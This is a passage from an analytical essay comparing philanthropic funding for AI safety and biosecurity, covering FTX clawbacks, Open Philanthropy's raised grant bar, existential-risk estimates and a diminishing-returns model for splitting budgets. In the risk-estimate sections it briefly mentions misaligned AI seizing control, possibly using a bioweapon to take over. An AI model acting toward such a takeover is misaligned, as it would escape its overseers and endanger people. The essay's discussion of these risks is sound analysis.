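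Recipients of older grants could still have to return the money, however. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours, settled with the FTX estate in late 2023. According to its *EV updates*, it paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Some of this may have come from other donors, since Effective Ventures said that any money not originally from FTX was used with the original donor's knowledge and support.

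In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month, and said it might sue those who refused. A lawyer told Reuters that about a dozen people with Future Fund grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims.

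To recover FTX's donations, the estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 of them and contacted over 300 nonprofits, which had together received more than $200 million, according to the court-appointed FTX Examiner (2024). They pursued the largest donations first and concluded that the smallest would probably cost more to recover than they were worth. By March 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. If that total includes the Effective Ventures settlement, nearly two-fifths of it came from that charity, which worked mainly on building the effective altruism movement.

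People with small grants were also at risk. Molly, writing for Open Philanthropy's in-house legal team in *FTX Examiner Report*, knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and she could not tell what cutoff the lawyers were using. She also urged readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see any comments they posted.

The FTX estate's claims for repayment probably affected the two fields differently. Up to June 2022, the Future Fund's AI grants averaged about $260,000, while its biosecurity grants and investments averaged about $1 million. If the estate pursued the largest sums first, it would tend to reach biosecurity organizations first. More of the AI safety recipients were students and independent researchers, who had often spent the money on rent and could not easily repay it.

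In October 2023, the FTX estate asked the court for a subpoena to get information from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the nonprofit in 2022, about a third as much as the Future Fund had reported for all its AI grants by June of that year.

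Investments raised a separate problem, mostly for biology. An estate can sell the shares it holds in a company, so it may have less reason to demand its cash back. But the FTX estate did sue over Latona Biosciences Group, supposedly a nonprofit in the Bahamas. The estate alleged that Latona and the FTX Foundation had put more than $71 million of mixed customer and company money into life sciences companies while hiding who would profit. By May 2024 the parties had settled all claims except those against Bankman-Fried. Life sciences is a much wider category than biosecurity, so adding the whole $71 million to biosecurity's losses would be wrong. Some of it may also overlap with the vaccine and testing investments on the Future Fund's own list.

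The FTX estate kept filing claims up to the two-year limit. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, counted more than thirty suits filed within a few days in November 2024, several of them against political committees and nonprofits.

### Emergency funding and the pause

Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but the collapse changed its grantmaking within days. In November 2022, Karnofsky announced that it was pausing most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism community building, and that he hoped the pause would last about a month. Staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet a higher standard. Open Philanthropy would honor its existing commitments and prevent damaging disruptions at its core grantees.

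The pause also affected groups that had never taken FTX's money, because they now had to compete for funding with groups that had. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in the discussion under the resignation statement that he had preferred a Future Fund grant to one from Open Philanthropy, partly because it would leave other funders with more money for other projects. He also expected it to give Lightcone more independence. With the Future Fund gone, grantees like Lightcone might need money from those other funders.

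Open Philanthropy then invited affected grantees in AI safety, biosecurity and community building to apply for help. Its announcement, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, covered people whose money had never arrived and people who wanted to set aside what they had received so they could return it. The form was short, and one applicant reported that it asked for the old Future Fund application instead of new material. Staff would consider the value of continuity but otherwise hold these projects to the same rising standard as any others. They expected to reject some, possibly a sizeable fraction.

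One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy guarantee to cover clawbacks, which might cost little and would spare grantees a lot of worry. Another pointed out that the guarantee could encourage clawback lawsuits, because few people would bother to sue a graduate student with no savings unless a rich foundation had promised to pay. Open Philanthropy didn't expect to offer such a guarantee.

Nobody has shown how much of the funding gap the emergency program filled in either field. Five months after it opened, a reader asked how many grants it had made and how much they totaled, but got no reply.

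### How much the bar rose

The pause ended around the turn of the year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how his team had set the new bar, the minimum expected good per dollar that a grant had to meet.

Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months, along with some grants by FTX-associated funders. Karnofsky merged these rankings into one list, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and divided it into tiers. He and his colleagues then calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier and compared it with what they could afford to spend each year.

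Open Philanthropy wanted a budget that would use up its longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years. If capital earns 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting sum each year exhausts it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% exhausts it in 50. Open Philanthropy decided to fund all grants in the top four tiers, and those in the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant would take little time to investigate.

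About 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grants, by dollar value, would have reached the top four tiers, and about 70% would have reached the top five. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules. He stressed that the other 45% weren't bad grants.

These percentages don't represent a cut in spending. Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because many more good projects now lacked a funder. He also said that spending under the new policy could roughly double before reaching a rate that would exhaust the capital in about 20 years. Based on the figures above, the new policy would spend around 4% of capital a year, less than the assumed return. Open Philanthropy could have afforded a lower bar for a while, but chose to keep money available for better opportunities later.

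Some readers of the November announcement wanted faster spending. One argued that the collapse had removed money but not talented people or good ideas, so the next dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. He still agreed that the bar for funding had to rise somewhat after an unexpected shortfall. Another objected that a project wasn't worth saving just because FTX had chosen it, and suggested three-month exit grants for people whose projects would have to close.

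Karnofsky gave no separate percentages for AI and biosecurity. Because the ranking relied so heavily on the team leaders, one field may well have lost more of its grants than the other. Separate percentages might not be very informative anyway, since the 18 months seem to include the $38.9 million grant to CSET, and the AI percentage would depend heavily on that grant's tier.

Good Ventures' listed biosecurity grants rose slightly from 2022 to 2023 while its AI grants fell, so there is no sign in the published totals that Open Philanthropy made biosecurity bear the shortfall. By late 2023, Open Philanthropy was hiring for more than 20 positions in its work on global catastrophic risks.

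AI safety applicants also faced a higher standard at the LTFF. At the end of 2022, the fund raised its standard so much that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed to meet it. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. In July 2023, the fund had less than $1 million in reserve and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the new standard.

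### Falling shares and fading interest in COVID-19

Karnofsky attributed the higher bar to the FTX collapse, the growing number of longtermist projects, and a fall in Open Philanthropy's available capital, which was partly due to a drop in Meta's share price. He did not say how much each had contributed.

He thought press estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth were much too low, partly because they left out money already in foundations. Moskovitz replied that Bloomberg's estimate was close, apart from about $3 billion in foundation assets. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* found little correlation between Bloomberg's figures and Open Philanthropy's yearly giving, which makes it less likely that the share price alone would have caused a sudden pause.

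The loss from FTX was more abrupt. The same analysis cited a Forbes figure of $160 million in FTX Foundation grants by September 2022 and included a guess that 50–80% of that, or $80–128 million, had gone to longtermist causes. Good Ventures' published grants for AI and biosecurity in all of 2022 came to about $110 million. Funding of roughly that size therefore stopped in a week, which very likely explains the timing of the pause. It is harder to say how much the collapse raised the bar for grants afterward, since the fall in shares and the growth of the field would both have raised it without FTX.

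The fall in share prices also can't explain much of any difference between the fields, because Good Ventures funded both from the same fortune. Fading interest in COVID-19 could explain a difference, since it affected only biosecurity. Congress had turned down the Bankman-Frieds' request for pandemic money before FTX failed, so some of the pandemic policy effort might have shrunk anyway. But a loss of public interest doesn't normally cut a lobbying group's revenue to almost nothing within a year. It more plausibly left fewer donors willing to replace the lost funding.

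### Did biosecurity lose more?

Biosecurity probably lost more than AI safety in proportion to its size, but that depends partly on what the Future Fund would have done next. The fund's early grants had favored biosecurity, while Good Ventures' 2022 grants favored AI. The table below is based on the fund continuing to give $100 million a year, the least it had planned to give in 2022. The percentages show each amount relative to Good Ventures' published grants to that field in 2022.

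| How the fund might have divided $100M a year | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Like all its grants up to June 2022 | $15M (20%) | $23M (63%) |
| Like its regranting alone | $35M (48%) | $3M (9%) |

If the fund had kept to its early pattern, biosecurity would have lost a far larger share of its funding than AI safety when the fund disappeared. If the fund had moved entirely to regranting, the method its staff liked best, AI safety would have lost much more. It would probably have done something in between, and it might also have given far more than $100 million, since Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion in mid-2022.

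OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and public attention to AI grew quickly. AI safety gained new funders in 2023, but biosecurity gained no comparable group, so a biosecurity nonprofit that fell below Open Philanthropy's new funding bar had few other funders to approach.

Losing a grant halfway may also do more damage to biological projects. A researcher who works on a laptop can look for three months' salary and carry on, but an antibody laboratory or a clinical trial that receives only half its money may produce nothing useful.

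The vaccine and testing companies on the fund's list are an exception, since they can also turn to commercial investors. In AI, too, the largest sum connected with FTX was an investment rather than a grant. Bankman-Fried and other FTX staff led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. After FTX failed, its estate could sell its Anthropic shares, whereas a nonprofit that had been promised a grant could be left with no money to pay its staff.

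## Whether AI should get several times more than biosecurity

The argument for giving AI safety several times as much as biosecurity has four premises:

1. AI poses the larger existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.
2. Money works about equally well against both risks, so doubling a field's funding removes the same fraction of either one.
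3. Other funders won't make up the shortfall if a large funder gives AI less.
4. Each dollar should go where it will do the most good.

Most of the dispute is about how much more AI safety should get. If money works equally well in both fields, two well-known sets of existential risk estimates imply splits from 3:1 to 30:1 in favor of AI, and Coefficient's 5.4:1 split in 2025 is within that range. A simple model of diminishing returns suggests that this split wastes little money under most of those estimates. But the result depends heavily on how much ordinary pandemic spending also protects against the worst pandemics.

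### How much larger the risk from AI is

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, estimated the existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%. She took the biological figure largely from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the organization's biosecurity program and has no obvious reason to understate the risk.

The philosopher Toby Ord saw a much smaller gap. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated the risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. His February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, described many changes in both fields but no clear direction for either risk. Scientists had developed several COVID vaccines within a year, when experts had expected at least a couple of years, but the UK and US then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next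 pandemic. Governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. Ord also noted that language models were not inherently agents, which is less reassuring now that companies sell AI agents.

AI is 12.5 times as dangerous as biology by the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, and three times as dangerous by Ord's figures. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the two errors ran in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as high as 27:1 or as low as 1:3. MichaelA suspected in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that even this understated the uncertainty. MichaelA was also unsure which dangers Ord's AI figure covered. It plainly includes AI systems that seize control, but it may leave out people who deliberately misuse AI, in which case the total risk from AI would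 be higher than 1 in 10.

Cotra's comparison has a similar problem. When a reader asked what the 1–3% covered, she guessed that it included people using AI to design worse pathogens but excluded a misaligned AI using a bioweapon to take over. Biological defenses could also help against such a takeover, so she thought the comparison somewhat favored AI. She didn't think the effect was large, because bioweapons are only one way an AI could take over.

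The same reader argued that comparing the chances of catastrophe understates the case for AI, because AI will also shape how good the future is and who holds power in it. Cotra agreed that anyone moved by those concerns has a stronger reason than most to choose AI. But she said that most generalists in the field work on AI takeover and ordinary misuse, which can fairly be compared directly with pandemics.

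### Doubts about the estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad has repeatedly criticized Ord's figure for biological risk. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) reviewed Ord's arguments for 1 in 30 and found little support for a number that high. Ord discusses accidents at laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous. Thorstad replies that a thousand-page report for the U.S. government on such research modeled at most 80 million deaths, far short of extinction. Ord also describes the Soviet bioweapons program's 9,000 scientists and its stockpiles of smallpox and plague, but does not mention an expert's conclusion that the program never produced a weapon able to change the outcome of a single battle.

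Thorstad also points out that Snyder-Beattie had earlier published estimates with Piers Millett, many of which were orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists. That makes the 1–3% figure look less settled than Cotra's reliance on Snyder-Beattie might suggest. One reader defended Ord by arguing that the danger lies mostly in what amateurs may be able to do decades from now, and nobody can yet have direct evidence about the biology of 2085.

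If Thorstad is right about biology alone, the case for favoring AI safety gets stronger. Cutting Cotra's biological midpoint to a tenth, from 2% to 0.2%, while leaving AI at 25% would raise the ratio from 12.5:1 to 125:1. But the same series of posts also covers an influential report on the risk from power-seeking AI. If forecasters have exaggerated both risks by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change. Dividing both by 100, for example, gives 0.25% and 0.02%, which is still 12.5:1. That kind of skepticism is a reason to give less to both fields and more to other causes, such as malaria.

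Forecasters may exaggerate the risk from AI more than biological risk. titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026) applies a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse to risk estimates. Someone who estimates many threats will overrate some and underrate others, and the overrated ones will tend to rise to the top of the list. The effect favors threats with little evidence behind them, because estimates of those threats have larger errors. In titotal's simulation of 100 threats, with estimates often wrong by a factor of 100, the top threat was overestimated by a median factor of about 60,000.

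That number depends on two uncertain assumptions: how rare very dangerous threats are compared with minor ones, and how large the errors in the estimates are. titotal acknowledges that the result could be off by orders of magnitude, though most of the settings they tried still produced a large exaggeration. The direction of the bias is more credible than its size. Pandemics have happened many times and an AI takeover never has, so AI's lead over biology is probably somewhat exaggerated.

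*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects forecasts of existential risk from AI altogether. A government can perhaps manage without them, but a funder with one budget for both AI safety and biosecurity has to compare them, because any division of the money implies a view about where it does more good.

Forecasters with good records give much lower numbers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a 2022 tournament that included "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually accurately. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1%, compared with 6% for specialists in the various risks. The superforecasters also estimated the chance that each danger would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their estimates were almost the same for AI (2.1%) and biology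 (1.8%), though AI specialists gave AI 12%.

These figures are a poor measure of existential risk, since humanity could lose a tenth of its population to a pandemic and recover. They are more useful to a funder who also cares about preventing deaths in lesser catastrophes. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and the superforecasters might well rate the risk from AI higher today.

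### The split that logarithmic returns imply

A funder divides its money between fields because the best projects in each one run out. If returns never diminished, the whole budget should go to whichever field does more good per dollar. A risk that is 12.5 times as large therefore doesn't automatically justify 12.5 times the money.

People often assume that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a field's money does the same amount of good. In *Areas of endeavour*, an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt explained why this might be roughly true of a field with many separate problems. Suppose the problems range from very easy to very hard, with about as many that cost $1–10 million to solve as cost $10–100 million, and that the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If people solve the easy ones first, each group costs ten times as much as the one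 before and yields about the same benefit.

Now let a funder give *a* dollars to AI and *b* dollars to biosecurity. Call the fraction of a risk that each doubling of money removes its tractability. The good done by the next dollar in AI is then proportional to AI risk × AI tractability ÷ *a*, and the same goes for biosecurity with *b*. If the next dollar would do more good in one field, the funder should move money there until the two are equal. That happens when

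*a* ÷ *b* = (AI risk × AI tractability) ÷ (biological risk × biosecurity tractability).

If the two fields are equally tractable, the best split of money between them matches the ratio of the risks. The formula already accounts for neglectedness, because the next dollar does less good as a field's funding (*a* or *b*) grows.

| Risk estimates | AI | Biology | Best split if equally tractable | Biosecurity's tractability for 5.4:1 to be right (AI = 1) | Money wasted at 5.4:1 if equally tractable |
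|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, midpoints | 25% | 2% | 12.5:1 | 2.3 | 3% |
| Cotra, low AI and high biology | 20% | 3% | 6.7:1 | 1.2 | under 1% |
| Cotra, high AI and low biology | 30% | 1% | 30:1 | 5.6 | 8% |
| Ord | 10% | 3.3% | 3:1 | 0.6 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, more than a tenth of humanity killed | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.2:1 | 0.2 | 22% |

Cotra's midpoint estimates justify Coefficient's 5.4:1 split between AI safety and biosecurity only if biosecurity is about 2.3 times as tractable. Even the values in her ranges that most favor biosecurity give a ratio of 6.7:1. Her estimates therefore imply that biosecurity already gets more than its share unless it is more tractable than AI safety, while Ord's imply that it gets too little unless AI safety is more tractable.

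The last column shows the share of its budget a funder could lose and still do as much good, if it divided the rest in the best way. That share is very small for most of the estimates, and the present split looks seriously wrong only under the superforecasters' figures. Choosing 5.4:1 when 12.5:1 was right would waste about 3% of the money, or roughly $13 million of the $416 million that Coefficient committed to the two fields in 2025. Choosing 5.4:1 when Ord's 3:1 was right would waste about as much. These losses are small because, near the best split, another dollar does almost as much good in one field as in the other.

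The benchmark assumes that returns are logarithmic, but they may not be. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with people working on all of them at once. Doubling the effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, whereas a logarithmic curve would have halved it. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt thought the difference came mostly from the model's artificially fixed supply of problems, but a slower decline in returns would justify a more uneven split.

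In 2016 Karnofsky guessed that giving a cause ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. If that were true at every level of spending, at large budgets returns would decline more slowly than on a logarithmic curve, and Cotra's midpoints would imply about 37:1. Karnofsky meant his guess only as a rough intuition about causes that already receive tens of millions of dollars a year.

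The logarithmic curve can also fail when a project is useless below a certain size. Raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for getting doses to billions of people. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Some biosecurity projects may have similar thresholds. If a stockpile of respirators is too small to keep power stations and water systems staffed, doubling it may not help much. AI research probably has fewer such thresholds, since one more researcher can usually take on one more question.

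### Whether money goes further in biosecurity

Despite her risk estimates, Cotra advised a number of generalists, meaning people good at operations, analysis, writing or getting things done, to leave AI for biosecurity. She thought biosecurity was far more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could remove a large part of the danger. Such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety research. She suggested pathogen detection, sterilization technology and stockpiling protective equipment, and thought the move would particularly suit engineers and physical scientists who wanted clear feedback on whether their work was succeeding.

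This is consistent with believing that AI is ten times as dangerous. In the model, a person or a dollar does more good in biosecurity whenever AI exceeds biosecurity by a larger factor in resources than in risk times tractability. But Cotra gave no figure for tractability, and wrote that biosecurity was "definitely not my lane". Her advice was also about people, not grants, and a generalist who is no use to a machine-learning laboratory may do more good in biosecurity even if the next dollar would do more good in AI.

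Ord gives some technical reasons to expect biosecurity money to achieve a lot. Cleaner indoor air and sequencing that detects any pathogen would work against threats that nobody has identified yet. They require little effort from the public, and they also reduce colds and flu. Research on them helps defenders without giving attackers much useful knowledge. Even so, Coefficient's biosecurity team no longer counts sequencing among its core priorities.

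AI safety has examples of successful grants too. Berger recalls a $250,000 grant in 2019 to students who wanted to run a summer program for future AI safety researchers as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The program, now called MATS, takes several cohorts of around 100 people each year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is fieldbuilding, the kind of generalist work whose value Cotra found hard to judge. One success chosen with hindsight doesn't show what the average fieldbuilding grant achieves, and neither side has a measured return for the whole field.

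The overlap between the two risks might matter more than any difference in tractability. Suppose a tenth of Cotra's 25% AI risk would come through pathogens that biological defenses could stop. Biosecurity would then address a risk of 4.5% instead of 2%, while AI safety would still address the full 25%. The best split would fall from 12.5:1 to 5.6:1, almost exactly what Coefficient chose, even if the two causes were equally tractable. A tenth may be too high, because an AI that can't use a pathogen might find another method, but a fairly small overlap is enough to change the best split substantially.

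### How much other funders give

So far the model has included only Coefficient's funding. If others also give, the value of the next dollar depends on each field's total funding from all donors, so Coefficient should choose its grants to bring those totals to the right ratio.

The most detailed estimate for biosecurity, from 2024, put philanthropic spending at about $1 billion a year. Funders in the effective altruism movement supplied roughly 4% of that, but they may have supplied 80% or more of the part aimed at global catastrophic biological risks. The largest donors to biosecurity as a whole were the Wellcome Trust at about $370 million, the Gates Foundation at $330 million, the vaccine coalition CEPI at $180 million and the Novo Nordisk Foundation at $110 million. Open Philanthropy, at $30 million, ranked between fourth and eighth.

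A researcher on contract to Open Philanthropy produced these figures in about 40 hours. The researcher spent most of that time searching the web for foundations that funded any of about twenty topics, from bioweapons to antimicrobial resistance, and setting a low and a high estimate for each foundation. The low estimates totaled $780 million and the high estimates $1.6 billion. As a rough check, the researcher took about 1% of all public health philanthropy, which gave an upper limit of $1.3 billion. The researcher settled on about $1 billion.

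To divide the money by topic, the researcher assumed that each foundation spent equally on every area it listed. A reader caught a mistake in the first version, which gave each area the foundation's full weight instead of a share of it. Another reader noticed that the $88.2 billion given as the U.S. government's annual biosecurity spending was a budget request covering five years. A better figure for 2023 was $24.3 billion. Neither correction changed the $1 billion figure for philanthropy. For antimicrobial resistance, the method produced roughly $140 million, well below an outside figure of $200–230 million.

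The researcher was about 70% confident that the true total lay between $500 million and $2 billion, and thought the estimate could be off by a factor of five depending on what counts as biosecurity. The 80% figure is even less reliable, because a reader got it by dividing the 4% by the researcher's guess that GCBR work made up at most 5% of the total. The GCBR category in the breakdown also consisted of effective altruist funders, so their dominance of it is partly a matter of definition. The searches are better evidence of that dominance, because almost the only other groups they found working on GCBRs were policy organizations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

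If the estimate is right, philanthropists gave about $53 million a year to GCBR work, including $23 million from donors outside Open Philanthropy. Outside donors gave much more to AI safety. For 2025, Manifund lists $60 million from Longview, $35 million from SFF, $30 million from a Swiss nonprofit called Macroscopic, about $15 million from the Tactical Opportunities Fund and $10 million from Schmidt Sciences. Smaller funders bring the total to about $157 million.

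Outside donors barely changed the 2025 ratio of AI safety to biosecurity funding. Including their money makes it 5.8:1, compared with 5.4:1 for Coefficient alone, though the biosecurity figure is a couple of years older than the AI one. On Cotra's midpoints, biosecurity would still have to be 2.2 times as tractable as AI safety for the overall ratio to be right.

That may have changed in 2026. Manifund's expected figures for funders other than Coefficient add up to about $850 million for AI safety, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview and $100 million each from Macroscopic and Astralis, a British foundation that pools money from more than a dozen donors. Several of these figures are ambitions or guesses. Longview has taken down the page that gave its target, Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling that also covers its other causes, and some money is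 counted twice because one funder gives through another. But if the total is roughly right and other funders' GCBR giving stays at $23 million, Coefficient's best split using Cotra's midpoints falls from 12.5:1 to about 8:1. More AI donors are a good reason for Coefficient to shift money toward biosecurity, provided those donors fund work similar to Coefficient's.

Biosecurity has far more outside money if general pandemic spending counts. Apart from the $53 million, philanthropists spend around $950 million a year on subjects such as vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on how pathogens cause illness. If one dollar in forty of that reduced GCBRs as much as a dollar aimed at them, then under the model, with Cotra's midpoints and equal tractability, Coefficient should give biosecurity nothing in 2025, because others would already have supplied enough. Governments spend up to $100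 billion a year on biosecurity, so an even smaller share of their budgets would have the same effect.

That conclusion is hard to accept, and the mistake may be treating all biosecurity as one field with a single curve of diminishing returns. Spending another billion dollars on flu vaccines doesn't use up the good opportunities to fund respirators for engineered pandemics. Some biosecurity spending may even increase the danger, because developing countermeasures often means keeping and growing the pathogen. Investigators traced the anthrax in the 2001 letter attacks to a U.S. Army laboratory. But a fast way to make vaccines could help against almost any pathogen, and one reader of the 2024 estimate argued that vaccine research and stronger health systems do reduce the worst risks.

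The same question arises for AI, since companies have commercial reasons to make their models controllable. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed to provide, over five years, computing power it valued at $250 million for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this commitment out of its totals. Nobody has a good estimate of the spillover in either field, and the case that biosecurity is neglected depends more on the size of that spillover than on the $1 billion figure.

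### Two rules for dividing the money

The logarithmic model follows a rule called equalizing marginal returns, under which a funder moves money between fields until the next dollar would do the same good in each. Berger wrote in March 2026 that Coefficient had historically worked this way within causes and sometimes across them, but that he wanted the staff to think about it less as budgets grew. Many of the best grants far exceeded the bar for funding, but only after the staff had recruited a founder or, in effect, built the organization themselves. Comparing the next dollar in each field misses these grants because the opportunities don't exist until somebody creates them.

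Berger praised Snyder-Beattie for taking responsibility for a whole problem in this way, with a plan that covers protective equipment, hardened buildings, detection and rapid medical treatments. His point complicates any comparison of the two fields, because if grantmakers create many of the best opportunities, a field with fewer grantmakers will appear to have less worth funding.

Coefficient's other rule is worldview diversification, which underlies the "buckets" in its 2018 framework. Each bucket is built on a different worldview, and the last dollar doesn't have to do the same good in each. Karnofsky defended the rule partly with a numerical example in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*. Suppose that one worldview looks five times as good as each of nine others, and that ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting everything into the favorite achieves 10 units of good, while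 splitting the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14. The argument still depends on diminishing returns, and Karnofsky conceded that it fails if the favorite is better by orders of magnitude.

His ethical argument doesn't depend on a common scale. He imagined people with different values negotiating before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would also support the others' causes, up to the point where returns fell sharply. By his estimate of diminishing returns, the rich person's own cause would lose about half of what it could have achieved, and everyone else's would gain a great deal. The argument against spreading the money this way is that philanthropists can't go bankrupt from a failed bet, so they should back their best guess and accept the chance of achieving nothing.

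Open Philanthropy's 2018 framework named three worldviews. One gave very high value to the long-term future, and the other two focused on the nearer term, one counting animals and the other not. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. AI safety and work on global catastrophic biological risks still fall under the same worldview, so dividing money among worldviews protects malaria prevention and farm animal welfare from a growing AI program, but not biosecurity.

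A funder could reasonably treat AI safety and biosecurity as separate worldviews. Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving, and he included disagreements about method. One such disagreement is how far to trust a 25% estimate for something that has never happened.

Suppose Coefficient gave half its money for the two fields to someone who accepted Cotra's midpoints and half to someone who accepted Ord's figures, and each used the logarithmic model to divide their half. The combined split would be 5.2:1. If Coefficient instead averaged Cotra's and Ord's risk estimates and equalized marginal returns, the split would be 6.6:1. The actual split of 5.4:1 falls between the two, though there is no sign that anyone at Coefficient calculated it this way.

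## Whether AI crowded out biosecurity funding

Without an AI program, the funders would probably have spent somewhat more on biosecurity, mainly because they would have had more staff time and more founders to support. There is little sign that the growth of AI safety funding cut biosecurity budgets, except perhaps in 2024. Whether AI safety took money from biosecurity does not determine whether the 5.4:1 split is right.

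### What counts as crowding out

AI crowded out biosecurity funding if biosecurity received less than the same funders would have given it had AI not drawn their money, their staff's time or their donors. Published grants give a rough figure for what biosecurity received. Nobody can observe what it would have received otherwise, so any estimate of that amount must be inferred from how the funders behaved.

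A useful way to judge whether AI crowded out biosecurity funding is to ask what equally wealthy donors would do if AI safety did not interest them. The comparison has to hold donors' wealth constant because AI has created a lot of it. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI fortunes could add $37–100 billion a year to the money people intend to give away. Most of that money wouldn't exist without the AI boom, so comparing today's funding with a world without the boom would make it seem that AI had taken no money from biosecurity.

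Biosecurity's share of Open Philanthropy's published grants to AI safety and biosecurity fell from 68% in 2020 to 33% in 2022, even though biosecurity grants rose from $27 million to $36 million. The share fell because AI safety grants grew faster, so the drop alone doesn't show crowding out. The rise in biosecurity grants doesn't rule it out either, since they might have reached $50 million without AI safety funding.

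A funder's departure from biosecurity counts as crowding out only if the money left because of AI. FTX's bankruptcy does not qualify, because it deprived both biosecurity and AI safety of a major donor.

A general downturn in funding would shrink biosecurity along with causes that don't compete with AI for the same staff or budget. A commenter on Jacco Rubens's tally of effective altruist grants compared 2022 with 2024 and found that funding had fallen by 13% for longtermist causes, 9% for global health, 21% for building the movement and 23% for animal welfare. These figures come from incomplete lists, but they suggest that AI shouldn't be blamed for every biosecurity group that lost a grant in those years.

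AI could have reduced biosecurity funding in four ways, and each should leave different evidence:

- **Fixed budget:** biosecurity loses roughly what AI gains, and the total stays level.
- **Grantmaker time:** money is available, but good biosecurity proposals wait because nobody is free to assess them.
- **Conversion:** a donor or fund that used to support biosecurity switches to AI.
- **People moving:** money and grantmakers are available, but too few people are starting biosecurity projects.

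### Whether AI's gains came out of biosecurity's budget

From 2021 to 2024, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants always moved in the opposite direction from its AI grants, as would happen if the two shared a fixed budget.

| Year | Change in AI | Change in biosecurity | Change in the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +$69M | −$17M | +$52M |
| 2022 | −$8M | +$26M | +$18M |
| 2023 | −$8M | +$3M | −$5M |
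| 2024 | about +$102M | about −$9M | about +$93M |
| 2025 | +$183M | +$35M | +$218M |

The 2024 changes are approximate because they compare published grants with Coefficient's own, wider totals.

The amounts do not fit a fixed budget well. AI gained four times as much as biosecurity lost in 2021, and about eleven times as much in 2024. The combined total stayed roughly level only in 2023, when biosecurity gained slightly. Even if funding for the two fields had moved independently, there would have been about a one in sixteen chance of four opposite moves in a row.

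Longer periods smooth out the effect of a few large grants. Biosecurity received about $115 million from 2021 through 2024, or $29 million a year, compared with a rate of about $30 million a year in the 19 months before that. AI funding rose from about $10 million a year to $98 million over the same two periods. Biosecurity funding therefore stayed about level as AI funding rose, and the dispute is about whether it would have grown without AI.

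Biosecurity funding was low in 2021 because neither the Center for Health Security nor the Nuclear Threat Initiative received one of its large grants that year. Small omissions from the published lists would not change this. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals* records $540,285 for work and study in December 2021, about 5% of that year's biosecurity money.

In early 2024, Open Philanthropy reported that its annual giving had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million. Its funding for AI and biosecurity could therefore both have grown without either reducing the other.

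### The tight year, 2024

The case for a fixed budget is strongest in 2024. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) said that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that fit its founders' ambition to spend down their fortune. Total giving may have dipped that year. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above its 2024 total, which implies that it directed roughly $700 million or less in 2024 unless the 2025 total was well above $1 billion. These totals may not all count the same things. But if total giving was flat or falling while AI funding grew quickly, funding for some other cause had to shrink.

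Biosecurity funding fell from $39 million in 2023 to $30 million in 2024. The drop looks larger if both years include only published grants. The lists kept by Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy include about $18 million in biosecurity grants that appear to date from 2024, less than half the 2023 figure.

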